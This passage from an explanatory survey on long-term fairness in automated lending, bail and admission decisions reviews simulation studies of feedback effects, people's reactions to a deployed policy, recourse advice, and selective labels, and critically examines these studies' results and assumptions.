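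This comparison exaggerates how much a lender loses by satisfying equal opportunity in each round. A lender can always satisfy it without a loss by refusing everybody. The losses arose because, by the paper's description, the short-term models approved anyone whose estimated chance of repaying was above 0.5, although the lender breaks even only at 0.8. For the same reason, the utility-seeking model may have earned less than the best myopic policy.

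The assumed responses also favoured convergence between the groups, because a member of the disadvantaged group who repaid a loan moved up one category with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 in the advantaged group. The paper is inconsistent about defaults, since a defaulter's score stays unchanged according to the text, but 90% of defaulters move to the lowest category under the printed probabilities.

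The simulation guarantees convergence under any fixed policy because, whatever the lender decides, everyone has at least a 3.3% chance each round of moving to any given category. After 20 rounds, at most 6% of the effect of a group's starting point can therefore remain. The method's contribution is to make the final state meet the fairness target.

The target covers only the final state, so the policy can be unfair before reaching it. In the first 20 rounds, the groups' approval rates differed widely. A poorly chosen target can also make a policy permanently unfair. One example is Rateike and colleagues' earlier policy that aimed to raise qualification and ended with a small loss. About 80% of each group would eventually have repaid a loan, but only about 40% got one. When the simulation assumed that refused applicants work to improve their scores, this policy refused everybody in the advantaged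 group. In the 2023 version, this policy had a smaller equal opportunity gap than the main policy for about 40 rounds and then became highly unfair.

### Subsidies and advice

The later version, from 2024, adds outside help while the policy is running. The theorem shows that a lasting change in how people move between scores affects the final state, while a one-off subsidy, which changes people's current scores, can only speed up or slow down convergence.

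In the two-score example, if a subsidy immediately raised the share of high scorers in group A from 20% to 50%, the share would be 58% after five rounds, compared with 51% without the subsidy, but it would still settle at 60%. If a training programme instead doubled the chance that a repaid loan lifts a low scorer in A to the high score, both groups could reach 75% high scorers with the lender approving every applicant. The lender would then earn 0.125 per applicant in the final state, more than under either profitable policy in the table.

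Rateike and colleagues simulated a sudden change in scores, like one a subsidy might cause, in three populations with different starting points. In two populations, the change brought the groups closer to equal opportunity on the way to the final state, and one of these populations stayed within the fairness limit from round 7 onwards. In the third, it increased unfairness and lengthened the path to the final state. The lender's total utility hardly changed in any population. Rateike and colleagues conclude that subsidies can prevent a long-term policy from sacrificing short-term fairness, but this evidently depends on who receives the money. The simulation leaves out the cost of the subsidy, which would matter if the lender had to pay.

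A programme that advised refused applicants on how to improve their scores had clearer benefits. The share of likely repayers who got a loan rose from about 81% to about 94% in the final state. Total utility also rose and total unfairness fell in all three populations. But the advice was implausibly effective. According to the printed probabilities, a refused member of the disadvantaged group moves up one category with probability 0.73 or 0.83, depending on whether they would have repaid, while someone who gets a loan and repays it moves up with probability 0.6.

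### Errors in the model and changes over time

All of these policies depend on correct predictions of how people respond. In the two-score example, suppose a repaid loan lifts low scorers in A with probability 0.15 instead of the 0.25 the lender assumed. The policy meant to equalise the groups would then leave A at 47% and B at 60%.

Rateike and colleagues tested such errors on the COMPAS reoffending records. Here a favourable decision is release before trial, and "qualified" means not being rearrested within two years. The fairness limit was an equal opportunity gap of 0.01. They compared a policy based on the true dynamics with three that had to learn them:

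| Source of the dynamics | Final utility | Final gap | Total utility over 200 rounds | Total gap over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.0489 | 0.009 | 9.81 | 3.3 |
| Estimated from past records | 0.0486 | 0.070 | 9.76 | 13.0 |
| Learned from scratch while in use | 0.0425 | 0.080 | 8.35 | 15.4 |
| Past records, then updated for 10 rounds | 0.0486 | 0.010 | 9.35 | 5.1 |

Using past records instead of learning from scratch avoided most of the loss in utility. But the policy based on past records alone exceeded the fairness limit sevenfold while losing less than 1% of its utility. Creager and colleagues found the same pattern with errors in repayment curves. Ten rounds of updating almost removed the excess, but this meant repeatedly changing the policy for the whole population, the kind of experimentation the method is supposed to avoid.

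Other tests suggest that the effect of estimation errors is hard to predict. In a separate COMPAS experiment, policies based on estimates were slightly fairer than the exact policy at one assumed cost of release and slightly less fair at another. With 50,000 simulated credit records, estimated policies had similar utility to the exact one and only somewhat larger gaps between groups, which were largest when the records came from a lender biased against the disadvantaged group. Rateike and colleagues suspect that the amount of data and its coverage of different kinds of people matter more than which policy produced the data.

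They also varied how fast scores change and whether refusals encourage or discourage people. But in each case they calculated a new policy from the correct dynamics, so these tests do not show what happens when the lender is wrong about the dynamics. The advice programme comes closer to testing this, because it changed people's responses while the policy stayed fixed. The final state remained fair, but this tested only one change, which made people's scores improve faster.

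The long wait for outcomes is an argument for the method but also a practical problem for it. Rateike and colleagues point out that it takes two years to observe reoffending and three to six years to see whether a student graduates, and that some loans last up to 30 years. A program that learns from its own decisions could therefore update its policy only every few years. However, a permanent policy also needs many rounds to reach its target. If a round lasts two years, the 20 rounds in the two-score example take 40 years. If people's responses change in that time, the lender has to estimate the dynamics again and calculate a new policy. Rateike and colleagues accept that no method can adapt well if the changes are fast.

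## When people change their behaviour in response to the policy

In most of the models so far, a lender's decisions change people's scores, but people keep applying no matter what happens to them. Real applicants may give up after a refusal, apply more often after an approval, or work towards the lender's requirements. Researchers use the term "performative environment" for a setting in which people react to the deployed policy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such settings, cites two studies that found that a model trained to be fair can become unfair after people react to it.

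### How a group disappears from the pool

The concern that a learned system can drive a group away goes back to Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their main example was speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with minority accents. People who get poor results stop using the product, so the next version has less data on them and serves them even worse. In the model, the expected number of users from group k changes as follows:

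Nₖ(t+1) = Nₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here Rₖ is the group's average loss, bₖ is the number of newcomers, and ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

A policy that is fair at first may not stay fair. Suppose a program must give every user the same number, and half of the users want −1 while the other half want +1. A user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want, and a share e^(−loss) of users stay. When the groups are equal in size, the number with the lowest average loss is 0, and 37% of each group stays. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, that number moves towards the one it wants, and a larger share of its members stays. The formula above implies that a small difference in size then grows by about 10% per round. In a simulated classification task with two groups of 1,000 users and similar accuracy at the start, Hashimoto and colleagues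 found that hardly any of the data came from one of the groups after 500 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to users with large losses, without needing to know who belongs to which group. They tested it on a text autocomplete system by asking 1,000 online workers to type tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. Among those typing African-American English, the share who said they would keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85. The study measured stated intentions and simulated the later rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the remedy is unsuitable for loans, because the users it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

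Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, asked whether the usual fairness rules prevent such losses. They concluded that a rule helps only if it equalises whatever drives people away, which they suggest could be rejection in the case of loans and jobs.

Suppose that 100 new people from each group apply in every round, approved applicants return in the next round, and refused applicants never do. The lender predicts repayment perfectly and approves everyone who would repay, which is always half of the applicants in group A and 80% in group B. If each group starts with 500 applicants, A falls to 350 after one round, 275 after two and eventually 200, while B stays at 500. The equal opportunity gap stays at zero because it covers only people who still apply. Demographic parity would keep the two pools equal here, since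 people leave only when they are refused.

Demographic parity may not help if people leave because of the policy's errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, once a group's share of users starts to fall, it keeps falling. This applies when the decision-maker minimises the average error among the remaining users, whether it uses demographic parity, equal opportunity or one cut-off for everybody. In their simulations, one group could come to make up most of the users under these rules, even when the other had more newcomers. Equalising the groups' error rates preserved their shares.

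### A lending simulator with reactions

Palit and colleagues built their simulator, Eutopia, to study these reactions in lending. It starts with 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on the Adult census records. A statistical model uses age, education, working hours and capital gains or losses to estimate whether a person earns more than $50,000, and this estimate sets the person's starting wealth. On average, men start with $13,200 more than women. Wealth and profit below are in thousands of simulated dollars.

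The average loan is about 30. The lender earns 18% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default. The borrower gains 17% of a repaid loan and loses nothing by defaulting. Each person has a fixed default probability between 5% and 25%. Within each group, the wealthiest people are the least likely to default, so the spread of risk is the same for men and women. The average default probability is 15%, just below the lender's break-even point of 15.3%.

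Applications depend on wealth and past approvals. If μ_g is a group's average wealth and μ the average of the two groups, the group's basic application rate, compared with normal, is

max( 0.25, 1 + 2(μ_g/μ − 1) )

If men's wealth is 10% above the average and women's is 10% below it, men apply 20% more often than normal and women 20% less. Each approval also briefly raises the application rate of the applicant's group. A refusal has no direct effect, so a group applies less often only because it misses these boosts or falls behind in wealth.

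Equal treatment can lead to very unequal outcomes when one group applies more often than another. Palit and colleagues tested a rule that was given everyone's default probability and approved every profitable applicant, who made up 51% of each group. Because men applied more often, their wealth grew 8.8 times as much as women's, and the wealth gap reached 1,517.

### Two learners and six fairness objectives

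The main comparison is between two learning programs. The ordinary learner treats the population as fixed. The anticipating learner simulates how its approvals would change wealth and applications, and accounts for those effects when it adjusts its policy.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two goals for a learner in this situation. A performatively stable policy is the best response to the population it has produced. A performatively optimal policy, which the anticipating learner aims for, gets the highest reward when each policy is evaluated on the population it would produce. For example, a lender that refuses everyone in a group may drive away the group's reliable members. Refusing those who remain is then the best response, so the policy is stable, but the lender might have earned more by keeping the reliable members.

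It also has an advantage because it simulates reactions with Eutopia's own equations, while a real lender would have to estimate how approvals affect future applications.

Each learner maximises profit plus a fairness term based on either average wealth or the approval rate among creditworthy applicants. "Creditworthy" here means having a high estimated chance of earning over $50,000, not a record of repayment. For either measure, the term can reward a higher total across the two groups, a higher figure for the worse-off group, or a smaller gap between the groups. Palit and colleagues trained each version for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps, then deployed it for another 3,000 while it continued to learn. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

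### What it cost to close the wealth gap

The table shows the anticipating learner's results at the end of deployment, with the standard deviation over the ten seeds. An inequality ratio above 1 means that men's wealth grew more than women's.

| Objective besides profit | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Inequality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 ± 0.19 | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 |
| Smaller gap in approval rates | 7.44 ± 0.41 | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 |
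| Higher total of approval rates | 6.76 ± 1.14 | 535 ± 1,187 | 1.78 |
| Higher approval rate for the worse-off group | 6.71 ± 1.23 | 208 ± 1,329 | 1.23 |
| Smaller wealth gap, fixed weight | 4.91 ± 0.58 | 46.5 ± 82.1 | 1.05 |
| Smaller wealth gap, automatic weight | 1.30 ± 0.97 | 71.9 ± 298 | 1.06 |
| Higher total wealth | 4.72 ± 1.35 | 1,956 ± 1,013 | 0.14 |
| More wealth for the worse-off group | 1.27 ± 0.06 | 3,082 ± 27 | 0.10 |

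The policy with a fixed weight on the wealth gap, discussed earlier, earned about 35% less than the profit-maximising policy and had a wealth gap about 96% smaller. The difference in profit is much larger than the variation between random seeds.

The gaps in the table are harder to interpret, because Palit and colleagues averaged the difference between men and women over the seeds before taking its absolute value. A run in which men end 1,000 ahead therefore cancels out a run in which women end 1,000 ahead. If the results of the runs are normally distributed, the average absolute gap in a single run is about 76 under the fixed weight, which is still a reduction of around 94%. But the same calculation gives more than 1,000 for the objectives that raise the total approval rate or the worse-off group's rate. A typical run under either of these objectives may therefore be hardly any fairer than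 one under profit maximisation, although the table shows much smaller gaps for them.

The loss of profit also depends heavily on the weight. Palit and colleagues first let the program adjust the weight, raising it after each episode in which the wealth gap exceeded 12% of average wealth and lowering it otherwise. The weight swung between its minimum and maximum, and profit was 83% below that of the maximum-profit policy. They then fixed the weight at 1.87, the level at which two of the automatically adjusted weights had crossed during training. They report results for only this fixed weight, so the results do not show how profit falls as the wealth gap narrows.

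Trying to raise the wealth of the worse-off group failed for a different reason. The program first favoured women, who overtook men in wealth and began to apply more often. It ended up approving almost everyone, so it could no longer help men by approving more of them.

Part of the 35% cost comes from the simulator's formula for applications, which brings the lender more business when inequality is large. When men and women are equally wealthy, both apply at the normal rate. If one group's wealth is 80% above the average and the other's is 80% below, the richer group applies at 2.6 times the normal rate and the poorer at the minimum of 0.25 times, so total applications are over 40% higher. Under the policy with the fixed wealth-gap weight, the lender received about 6.8 million applications, compared with 7.3 million under the penalty on approval-rate gaps. It also made about 16% fewer loans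 and earned about a fifth less on each.

Eutopia also leaves out one way that fairer lending can recover its cost to the lender, because a borrower's default probability never changes. Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation showed fairer policies overtaking less fair ones on both counts, and they also prove a condition under which policies with a small weight on fairness do so. An extra loan at the lender's break-even point costs the lender nothing today, so lowering the cut-off slightly for the disadvantaged group is profitable if such a loan leaves the borrower, on average, more valuable to the lender than a refusal would.

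This result applies when the fairness measure depends only on the worse-off group. If it measures the gap between the groups, the lender may also refuse more people in the better-off group. The later gain from the worse-off group must then outweigh the loss from the better-off group.

### The same policy against other comparators

The measured cost of the fixed-weight policy depends on the baseline, as noted earlier. Besides the two profit-only learners, the table includes two fixed rules:

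| Comparison policy | Its profit (millions) | Profit of the fair policy, 4.91 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that knows every default probability | 8.96 | 45% lower |
| Anticipating learner, profit only | 7.50 | 35% lower |
| Approve everybody | 1.13 | 4.3 times as high |
| Ordinary learner, profit only | 1.09 | 4.5 times as high |

The ordinary learner approved nearly every applicant under most objectives and earned about as much as a rule that approves everybody, so it is a very weak baseline. The first row is too high a standard, because no lender knows every applicant's risk.

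Palit and colleagues attribute the anticipating learner's success to its accounting for how people react to the policy, but the two learners also differ in how they evaluate decisions. The ordinary learner evaluates each decision by the combined result for everyone who applied at the same time, which makes it hard to tell good loans from bad ones. The anticipating learner calculates the expected effect of each approval directly.

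A third program suggests that this difference matters. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, also did not account for people's reactions. With a wealth-gap penalty, it earned 5.26 million and had a wealth gap of 8. With approval-rate objectives, it earned about 7.0 million, but the fairness term was inactive most of the time. By that comparison, closing the wealth gap cost about 25% of profit. Palit and colleagues did not use this program as their main baseline because it settled on almost the same cut-off under most objectives. Its results still show that a learner can do well in Eutopia without anticipating reactions.

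### Why the equal opportunity penalty stopped working

The penalty on approval-rate gaps produced almost the same profit and wealth gap as no penalty. The penalty's weight adjusts automatically and rises only while the gap in approval rates among creditworthy applicants is above 0.10. The program soon brought the gap within this limit, and the weight fell to its minimum within 40 episodes, after which the program was essentially maximising profit.

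The limit was easy to meet because men and women had the same distribution of default risk, so a profitable policy approves similar shares of both. The program ended up approving 65% of applications from each group. But men filed 5.8 million applications and women only 1.5 million, so men received about four times as many loans. Women fall behind here because they apply less, whereas in the model of Liu and colleagues the harm comes from defaults.

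A wealth-gap penalty does not switch itself off in this way, because the gap reopens whenever one group starts to apply more.

### Who received loans

The objectives also differed in how they spread loans within each group:

| Penalty | Loans per man | Loans per woman | Men never served | Women never served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 318 | 80 | 24% | 21% |
| Wealth gap, fixed weight | 174 | 161 | 1% | 1% |
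| Wealth gap, automatic weight | 243 | 227 | 0% | 0% |

Under the three objectives based on approval rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. This exclusion is hard to escape in Eutopia because people's default risk never improves. With the fixed wealth-gap weight, almost everyone got at least one loan, but the tenth of each group that received the most loans still got about a fifth of the group's loans.

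Under the approval-rate penalty, the share of women who received a loan per episode peaked at 5–7% and then fell to about 2%, while the share of men rose to 12%. Palit and colleagues say that women gradually stop applying, but the formula keeps their basic application rate at or above a quarter of the normal level.

The broad access to loans under the wealth-gap penalty looks better in Eutopia than it might in practice, because a loan there can never harm a risky applicant.

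### How far the results depend on the settings

Palit and colleagues also varied the strength of people's reactions and the initial wealth gap, using the automatic weight. This time they calculated the gap in each run before averaging, which gave 252 under the standard settings instead of 72. Halving the strength of reactions reduced the gap to 96 ± 30. Doubling it raised the gap to 1,201 ± 1,193, and profit fell by 29%, so the penalty worked in some runs and failed in others.

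Doubling the initial wealth gap raised the final gap to 673 ± 683 and reduced profit by 55%. Halving the initial gap also raised the final gap, to 497 ± 563, but this is more likely noise than a real effect. These tests were not repeated with the fixed weight, so it is unclear whether the 35% cost would hold in a population that reacts more strongly.

### Advice on how to reverse a rejection

A refused applicant may also try to qualify next time. Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a favourable decision. Gumucio and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, propose a method called SCARF that plans such advice over several rounds. The decision policy stays the same, and the method works in four steps:

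1. A program looks at a person's initial features and plans a change for each round, such as a higher payment.
2. A causal model estimates how each change would affect the person's other features.
3. The fixed policy makes its decision, and another model predicts the person's features in the next round.
4. The program adjusts its advice to reduce the gap in approval rates and the distance between the groups' features, and to raise everyone's predicted chance of approval. A budget limits the total cost of the changes across all people and rounds.

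Gumucio and Zhang tested SCARF on invented data and on three features from the Taiwanese credit card dataset, and simulated the later rounds. They compared it with a model trained for demographic parity and with four methods that aim to equalise people's chances of improving or the effort they need to improve. The results are averages over 30 runs of 200 people each. The paper presents the fairness results mainly as graphs.

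On the invented data, the demographic parity model kept the groups' approval rates close, but their features moved rapidly apart. Under SCARF, the distance between the groups' features shrank over time. SCARF's gap in approval rates was slightly larger than the parity model's at first and nearly as small by the end. On the card data, SCARF also had lower long-term disparity than most other methods, and its short-term disparity was fairly stable. On both datasets, a larger budget reduced long-term disparity and, in later rounds, short-term disparity.

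There is little evidence on utility. On the synthetic data, SCARF's decisions were 86% accurate on average, compared with 84% for a method that changes the decision policy to equalise chances of improvement. This difference is small, given that the second method's accuracy varied by 4 points between runs. Accuracy also doesn't include the cost of helping people to improve, which a lender or a public programme would have to pay.

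Gumucio and Zhang prove that spreading help over several rounds does at least as well as giving it all in the last round. The proof assumes diminishing returns and that people's features stay the same when they get no help. Their simulations violate the second assumption, because a default worsens a borrower's features and each group's features drift over time. The proof does not compare spreading help out with giving it all in the first round, which could work better if improvements last.

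SCARF's simulated applicants follow all the advice they receive, and the lender never changes its rule. Gumucio and Zhang cite earlier work showing that people can complete the recommended steps and still be refused if the rule changes in the meantime.

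## When the outcomes of rejected applicants are never seen

To check equal opportunity, a lender has to know which applicants would repay, but it finds out only by lending to them. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are seen only after a favourable decision. Most of the simulations so far avoided the problem by giving the program every applicant's outcome. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues show what goes wrong when rejected applicants' outcomes are missing and propose a learning method for that case.

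In the invented example below, each group has 100 applicants. The lender never learns the figures in the last two columns, only their sum.

| | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Refused, would have repaid | Refused, would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Group B | 64 | 6 | 16 | 14 |

The lender approves 25 of the 50 people in group A who would repay, and 64 of the 80 in group B. These rates are 50% and 80%, so the equal opportunity gap is 30 percentage points.

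### Why the gap among approved applicants is always zero

If the lender calculates the gap from its loan records, it can count only the future repayers it approved, so it finds approval rates of 25 out of 25 in group A and 64 out of 64 in group B. Both rates are 100%, so the gap is zero, as it would be under any other policy that approves at least one future repayer in each group. A program that penalises this gap therefore chooses the same policy as one that only maximises profit.

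Valdrighi and colleagues also consider accuracy parity, which requires the same share of correct decisions in both groups, and qualification parity, which requires the same share of people who would repay. For these criteria, the gap among approved applicants can differ from zero, but a gap of zero doesn't mean the groups are equal overall. A lender could choose its borrowers so that 90% repay in each group, even if a far smaller share of group A as a whole would repay. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it depends only on decisions.

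### Filling in the missing outcomes

The lender could instead train a model on its borrowers and use it to predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in these predictions distort the measured disparity. Let rⱼ be the share of group j that the lender refuses. Let εⱼ be the predictor's average error among those people, meaning the predicted share of repayers minus the true share. For qualification parity,

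measured gap = true gap + (r_B ε_B − r_A ε_A)

For accuracy parity, the same bias has a minus sign. For equal opportunity, the errors change each group's approval rate separately:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − rⱼεⱼ / mⱼ)

where mⱼ is the share of group j that would repay according to the completed records.

Suppose the predictor expects 10 of the 70 refused applicants in group A to repay, when 25 would, and 20 of the 30 in group B, when 16 would. In group A, r × ε is 0.70 × (−0.214) = −0.15 and m is 0.35, so the measured approval rate among future repayers is 50% × 1.43 = 71%. In group B, r × ε is 0.04 and m is 0.84, so the measured rate falls from 80% to 76%. The same errors affect the three measures very differently:

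| Measure | True gap, B minus A | Measured gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 30 points | 5 points |
| Qualification parity | 30 points | 49 points |
| Accuracy parity | 8 points | −11 points |

A program trained to reduce the measured qualification gap can therefore succeed by exploiting the predictor's errors. Equal errors in the two groups don't prevent this, because the lender refuses more people in group A. If the predictor underestimated repayment by 10 points in both groups, the measured gap would be 4 points too large.

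The true disparity stays within a limit ω if the measured disparity and the bias are each within ω/2. Equal opportunity requires tighter limits, especially when the lender rejects many applicants and predicts their outcomes poorly.

### How SELLF works

Valdrighi and colleagues' method, SELLF, adds four things to PPO:

1. **Prediction.** A model learns from the outcomes of accepted applicants and fills in those of the rejected ones.
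2. **Reweighting.** Accepted applicants count for more in the model's training if they resemble people the policy usually rejects. If the policy accepts people with a certain score with probability π, the weight is proportional to (1 − π)/π. At π = 0.20, each accepted person stands in for 4 rejected ones. At π = 0.02, each stands in for 49, so a single default can change the estimate a lot. SELLF reduces the weights by also using data from earlier policies.
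3. **Disparity penalty.** SELLF takes over POCAR's penalty for excessive disparity, but calculates disparity with the predicted outcomes and starts the penalty at half the limit.
4. **Incentive to accept uncertain applicants.** A second penalty grows with the rejection rate and the average squared weight. The program can reduce it by sometimes accepting people it would otherwise almost always reject.

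In a lending test with accuracy parity, the largest weight without the last part rose above 150 in the disadvantaged group, compared with about 10 in the other group. When the incentive was weak or absent, the measured disparity ended up differing from the true disparity by more than 0.01. A stronger incentive brought the two together, but the strongest setting made the program accept too many people and produced the highest true disparity.

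Valdrighi and colleagues also prove a guarantee that replaces the unknown prediction error with an upper bound calculated from accepted applicants. The bound is very loose. By a rough calculation from the printed formula, it would leave an uncertainty of about 0.14 in the error even with 250,000 accepted people per group who perfectly resembled the rejected ones. With a disparity limit of 0.05, the guarantee for accuracy parity would cover only a lender that rejects fewer than about 9% of each group. The proof also has a gap, because the bound limits only overestimates of repayment and the proof uses it to limit underestimates too. The support for SELLF therefore comes from its test results.

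### Three tests and a starting balance

All three tests are simulations that start from real data and aim for a disparity of at most 0.05:

- In lending, applicants have one of ten credit score levels. They move up a level if they repay and down a level if they default. The criterion is equal opportunity.
- In the recidivism test, based on the COMPAS records, the program grants bail or refuses it. A released person who reoffends costs 0.9, one who doesn't earns 0.1, and the criterion is accuracy parity.
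- In school admission, based on a Brazilian national exam, the program selects students for a preparatory course, which raises their chance of passing later. The criterion is qualification parity.

The reported rewards include the balance of 1,000 that each program starts with. In another version of the recidivism test, a program that released nobody finished with exactly 1,000. The table below subtracts this starting balance. FOCOPS is another reinforcement learning method with constraints, and "SELLF with firm refusals" always rejects people whose probability of acceptance would otherwise be below 25%.

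| Program | Lending: disparity | Lending: gain | Recidivism: disparity | Recidivism: gain | School: disparity | School: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 0.38 | 625 | 0.09 | −1 | 0.15 | 220 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 627 | 0.06 | −161 | 0.14 | 203 |
| POCAR that sees all outcomes | 0.05 | 157 | 0.08 | −80 | 0.12 | 69 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 630 | 0.12 | −242 | 0.18 | 211 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 627 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.18 | 162 |
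| SELLF with firm refusals | 0.05 | 326 | 0.02 | −44 | 0.14 | 158 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 | 0.05 | −9 | 0.12 | 132 |

In lending, SELLF gained 61% less than PPO when the starting balance is excluded. The reported rewards, 1,246 for SELLF and 1,625 for PPO, include that balance and so differ by only 23%. The version with firm refusals also met the disparity limit of 0.05 but gained 48% less than PPO, so the limit can be met with a smaller loss than SELLF's.

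POCAR's disparity was 0.05 when it had all outcomes and 0.37 when those of rejected applicants were missing, but the version with all outcomes gained 75% less than PPO. Valdrighi and colleagues use that version as a reference for the fairness a program could reach without selective labels. It is a poor reference for the reward given up for fairness, since SELLF was fairer and earned more with less information. They attribute SELLF's higher reward to its higher acceptance rate.

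The recidivism test doesn't show how much utility is lost by requiring fairness, because no program made a gain. Releasing someone raises expected utility only if the chance of reoffending is below 10%, so the policy with the highest utility is close to detaining everybody. FOCOPS apparently detained everybody. Its disparity of 0.13 equals the difference between the groups' reoffending rates, which is what accuracy parity measures when nobody gets bail. When Valdrighi and colleagues repeated the test with equal opportunity as the fairness measure, FOCOPS and SELLF with firm refusals reached zero disparity by releasing practically nobody. The researchers acknowledge that this might be unethical.

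In school admission, SELLF gained 40% less reward than PPO and reduced disparity only from 0.15 to 0.12. No program reached 0.05, because the students' starting qualifications and the effect of ageing mattered more than who got a place. Still, SELLF raised the disadvantaged group's qualification the most. When the criterion was equal opportunity, SELLF cut disparity from 0.27 to 0.04 and gained 24% less reward than PPO. The results for that criterion also list FOCOPS with a disparity of 0.05 and no loss of reward, but this may be a mistake, because the paper's discussion doesn't include FOCOPS among the programs that met the limit.

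SELLF helped under some criteria but not all. In lending with accuracy parity, the disparity was 0.04 with PPO and 0.07 with SELLF. With qualification parity, every program ended with a disparity of 0.42. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each program once and repeated only the deployment, so small differences between programs may be due to chance in training.

In a summary for general readers, Valdrighi and colleagues write that their results prove fair AI can be deployed in real-world scenarios with incomplete data. Those results come from simulations, which cannot prove this. The paper itself is more cautious and notes that deploying a policy in order to learn might be infeasible in high-stakes settings.

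### What it costs to learn about rejected people

A lender that starts with too strict a cut-off may never find out. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, proved this for learning methods that change a rule only when it makes visible mistakes. If the lender predicts correctly for everyone it approves, its data give it no reason to lower the cut-off. They also simulated a bank that learned from American credit scores above a starting cut-off. When that cut-off was 650 or more, the resulting policy was essentially useless, however much data the bank collected.

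If the lender approved people by tossing a coin, its borrowers would be a random sample of all applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues consider this either too harmful to the decision-maker's utility or unethical, since in the courts it would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip. They prove that it is enough to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. If a lender randomly approves 10 of 100 similar applicants and 6 repay, it can estimate that 60 of the 100 would have repaid, though with only 10 loans the standard error is about 15 percentage points.

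Such loans can be expensive. If the lender in the running example approves 100 people who repay with probability 0.50 in order to learn about 1,000, it can expect 50 of the borrowers to default and a total loss of 150.

One online lender, Monedo, approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of them went bad, meaning that the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way. The random sample therefore contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary loans would have.

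The random sample of approvals showed that credit models look better than they are when a lender tests them only on people it accepted. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a correction that also uses the application data of rejected people. They estimate that using it to choose the approval rate would raise profit by about 8%. The correction doesn't need random approvals, but they needed the random sample to check it. The correction requires lenders to keep data on people they rejected, which raises privacy concerns. The study did not compare demographic groups.

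When fairness is the aim, the harm from lending in order to learn is likely to fall mostly on the disadvantaged group. The lender has accepted fewer of its members, so SELLF's weights are largest for them and its incentive favours lending to them. More of them get loans, but the extra defaults can widen the gap the lender wants to close. In bail decisions, a defendant whom a court releases partly in order to learn may harm other people. Never releasing such defendants also does harm, because some who would have hurt no one stay in jail, and the mistake never appears in the records.

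A lender can limit these costs by restricting whom it tests. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) proposes the following procedure:

1. Approve everyone above the current cut-off.
2. Set a lower bound, and approve people between the bound and the cut-off with a small probability.
3. Refuse everyone below the bound.
4. Use the new outcomes to update the estimated scores of qualified and unqualified people, then adjust the cut-off and the bound.

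In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) extend this procedure with cheaper tests, such as a small loan before a large one or an internship before a permanent job. A small loan puts less money at risk but is weaker evidence, because someone may repay it and still default on a larger one. They show that full-sized loans correct the lender's estimates faster but, under certain conditions, cost more.

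### People the lender never accepts

Bounded exploration never tests applicants below the bound. Yang and colleagues prove that the procedure can still correct biased estimates if each group of scores has a single-peaked distribution. The lender's conclusions about applicants below the bound therefore depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

SELLF's guarantee instead assumes overlap, meaning that everyone the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. The version with firm refusals violates this assumption but still met the limit in lending. This was a mild test, because a new program's decisions are close to random, so it probably accepted every kind of applicant at some point early in training. A bank that has always refused people with credit scores below 600 has no data on how they would repay.

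Without overlap or further assumptions, the data may barely constrain the gap. In the first table, anywhere from none to all of the 70 refused applicants in group A might have repaid, so the approval rate among future repayers could be anywhere from 26% to 100%. In group B, the range is 68% to 100%. The true gap could therefore be as large as 74 points in B's favour or 32 points in A's.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the same problem for the whole frontier between fairness and accuracy. If earlier decision-makers could have selected people in any way, the data only narrow down where the frontier lies. To estimate it exactly, researchers must assume overlap and that selection depended only on recorded information. Even without these assumptions, researchers can sometimes show from the data that an existing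 policy is inefficient. For such a policy, when accuracy means correct classification and fairness means demographic parity, Liu and colleagues can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing, even if the records contain everything that influenced the decision. They suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes by using cases on which experts consistently agree. If the experts share a prejudice, however, this would build that prejudice into the data.

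Differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace deliberate exploration. New York City assigns bail judges to cases almost at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used this variation across 595,186 cases and 268 judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone. A prediction algorithm they tested, which did not use race, recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

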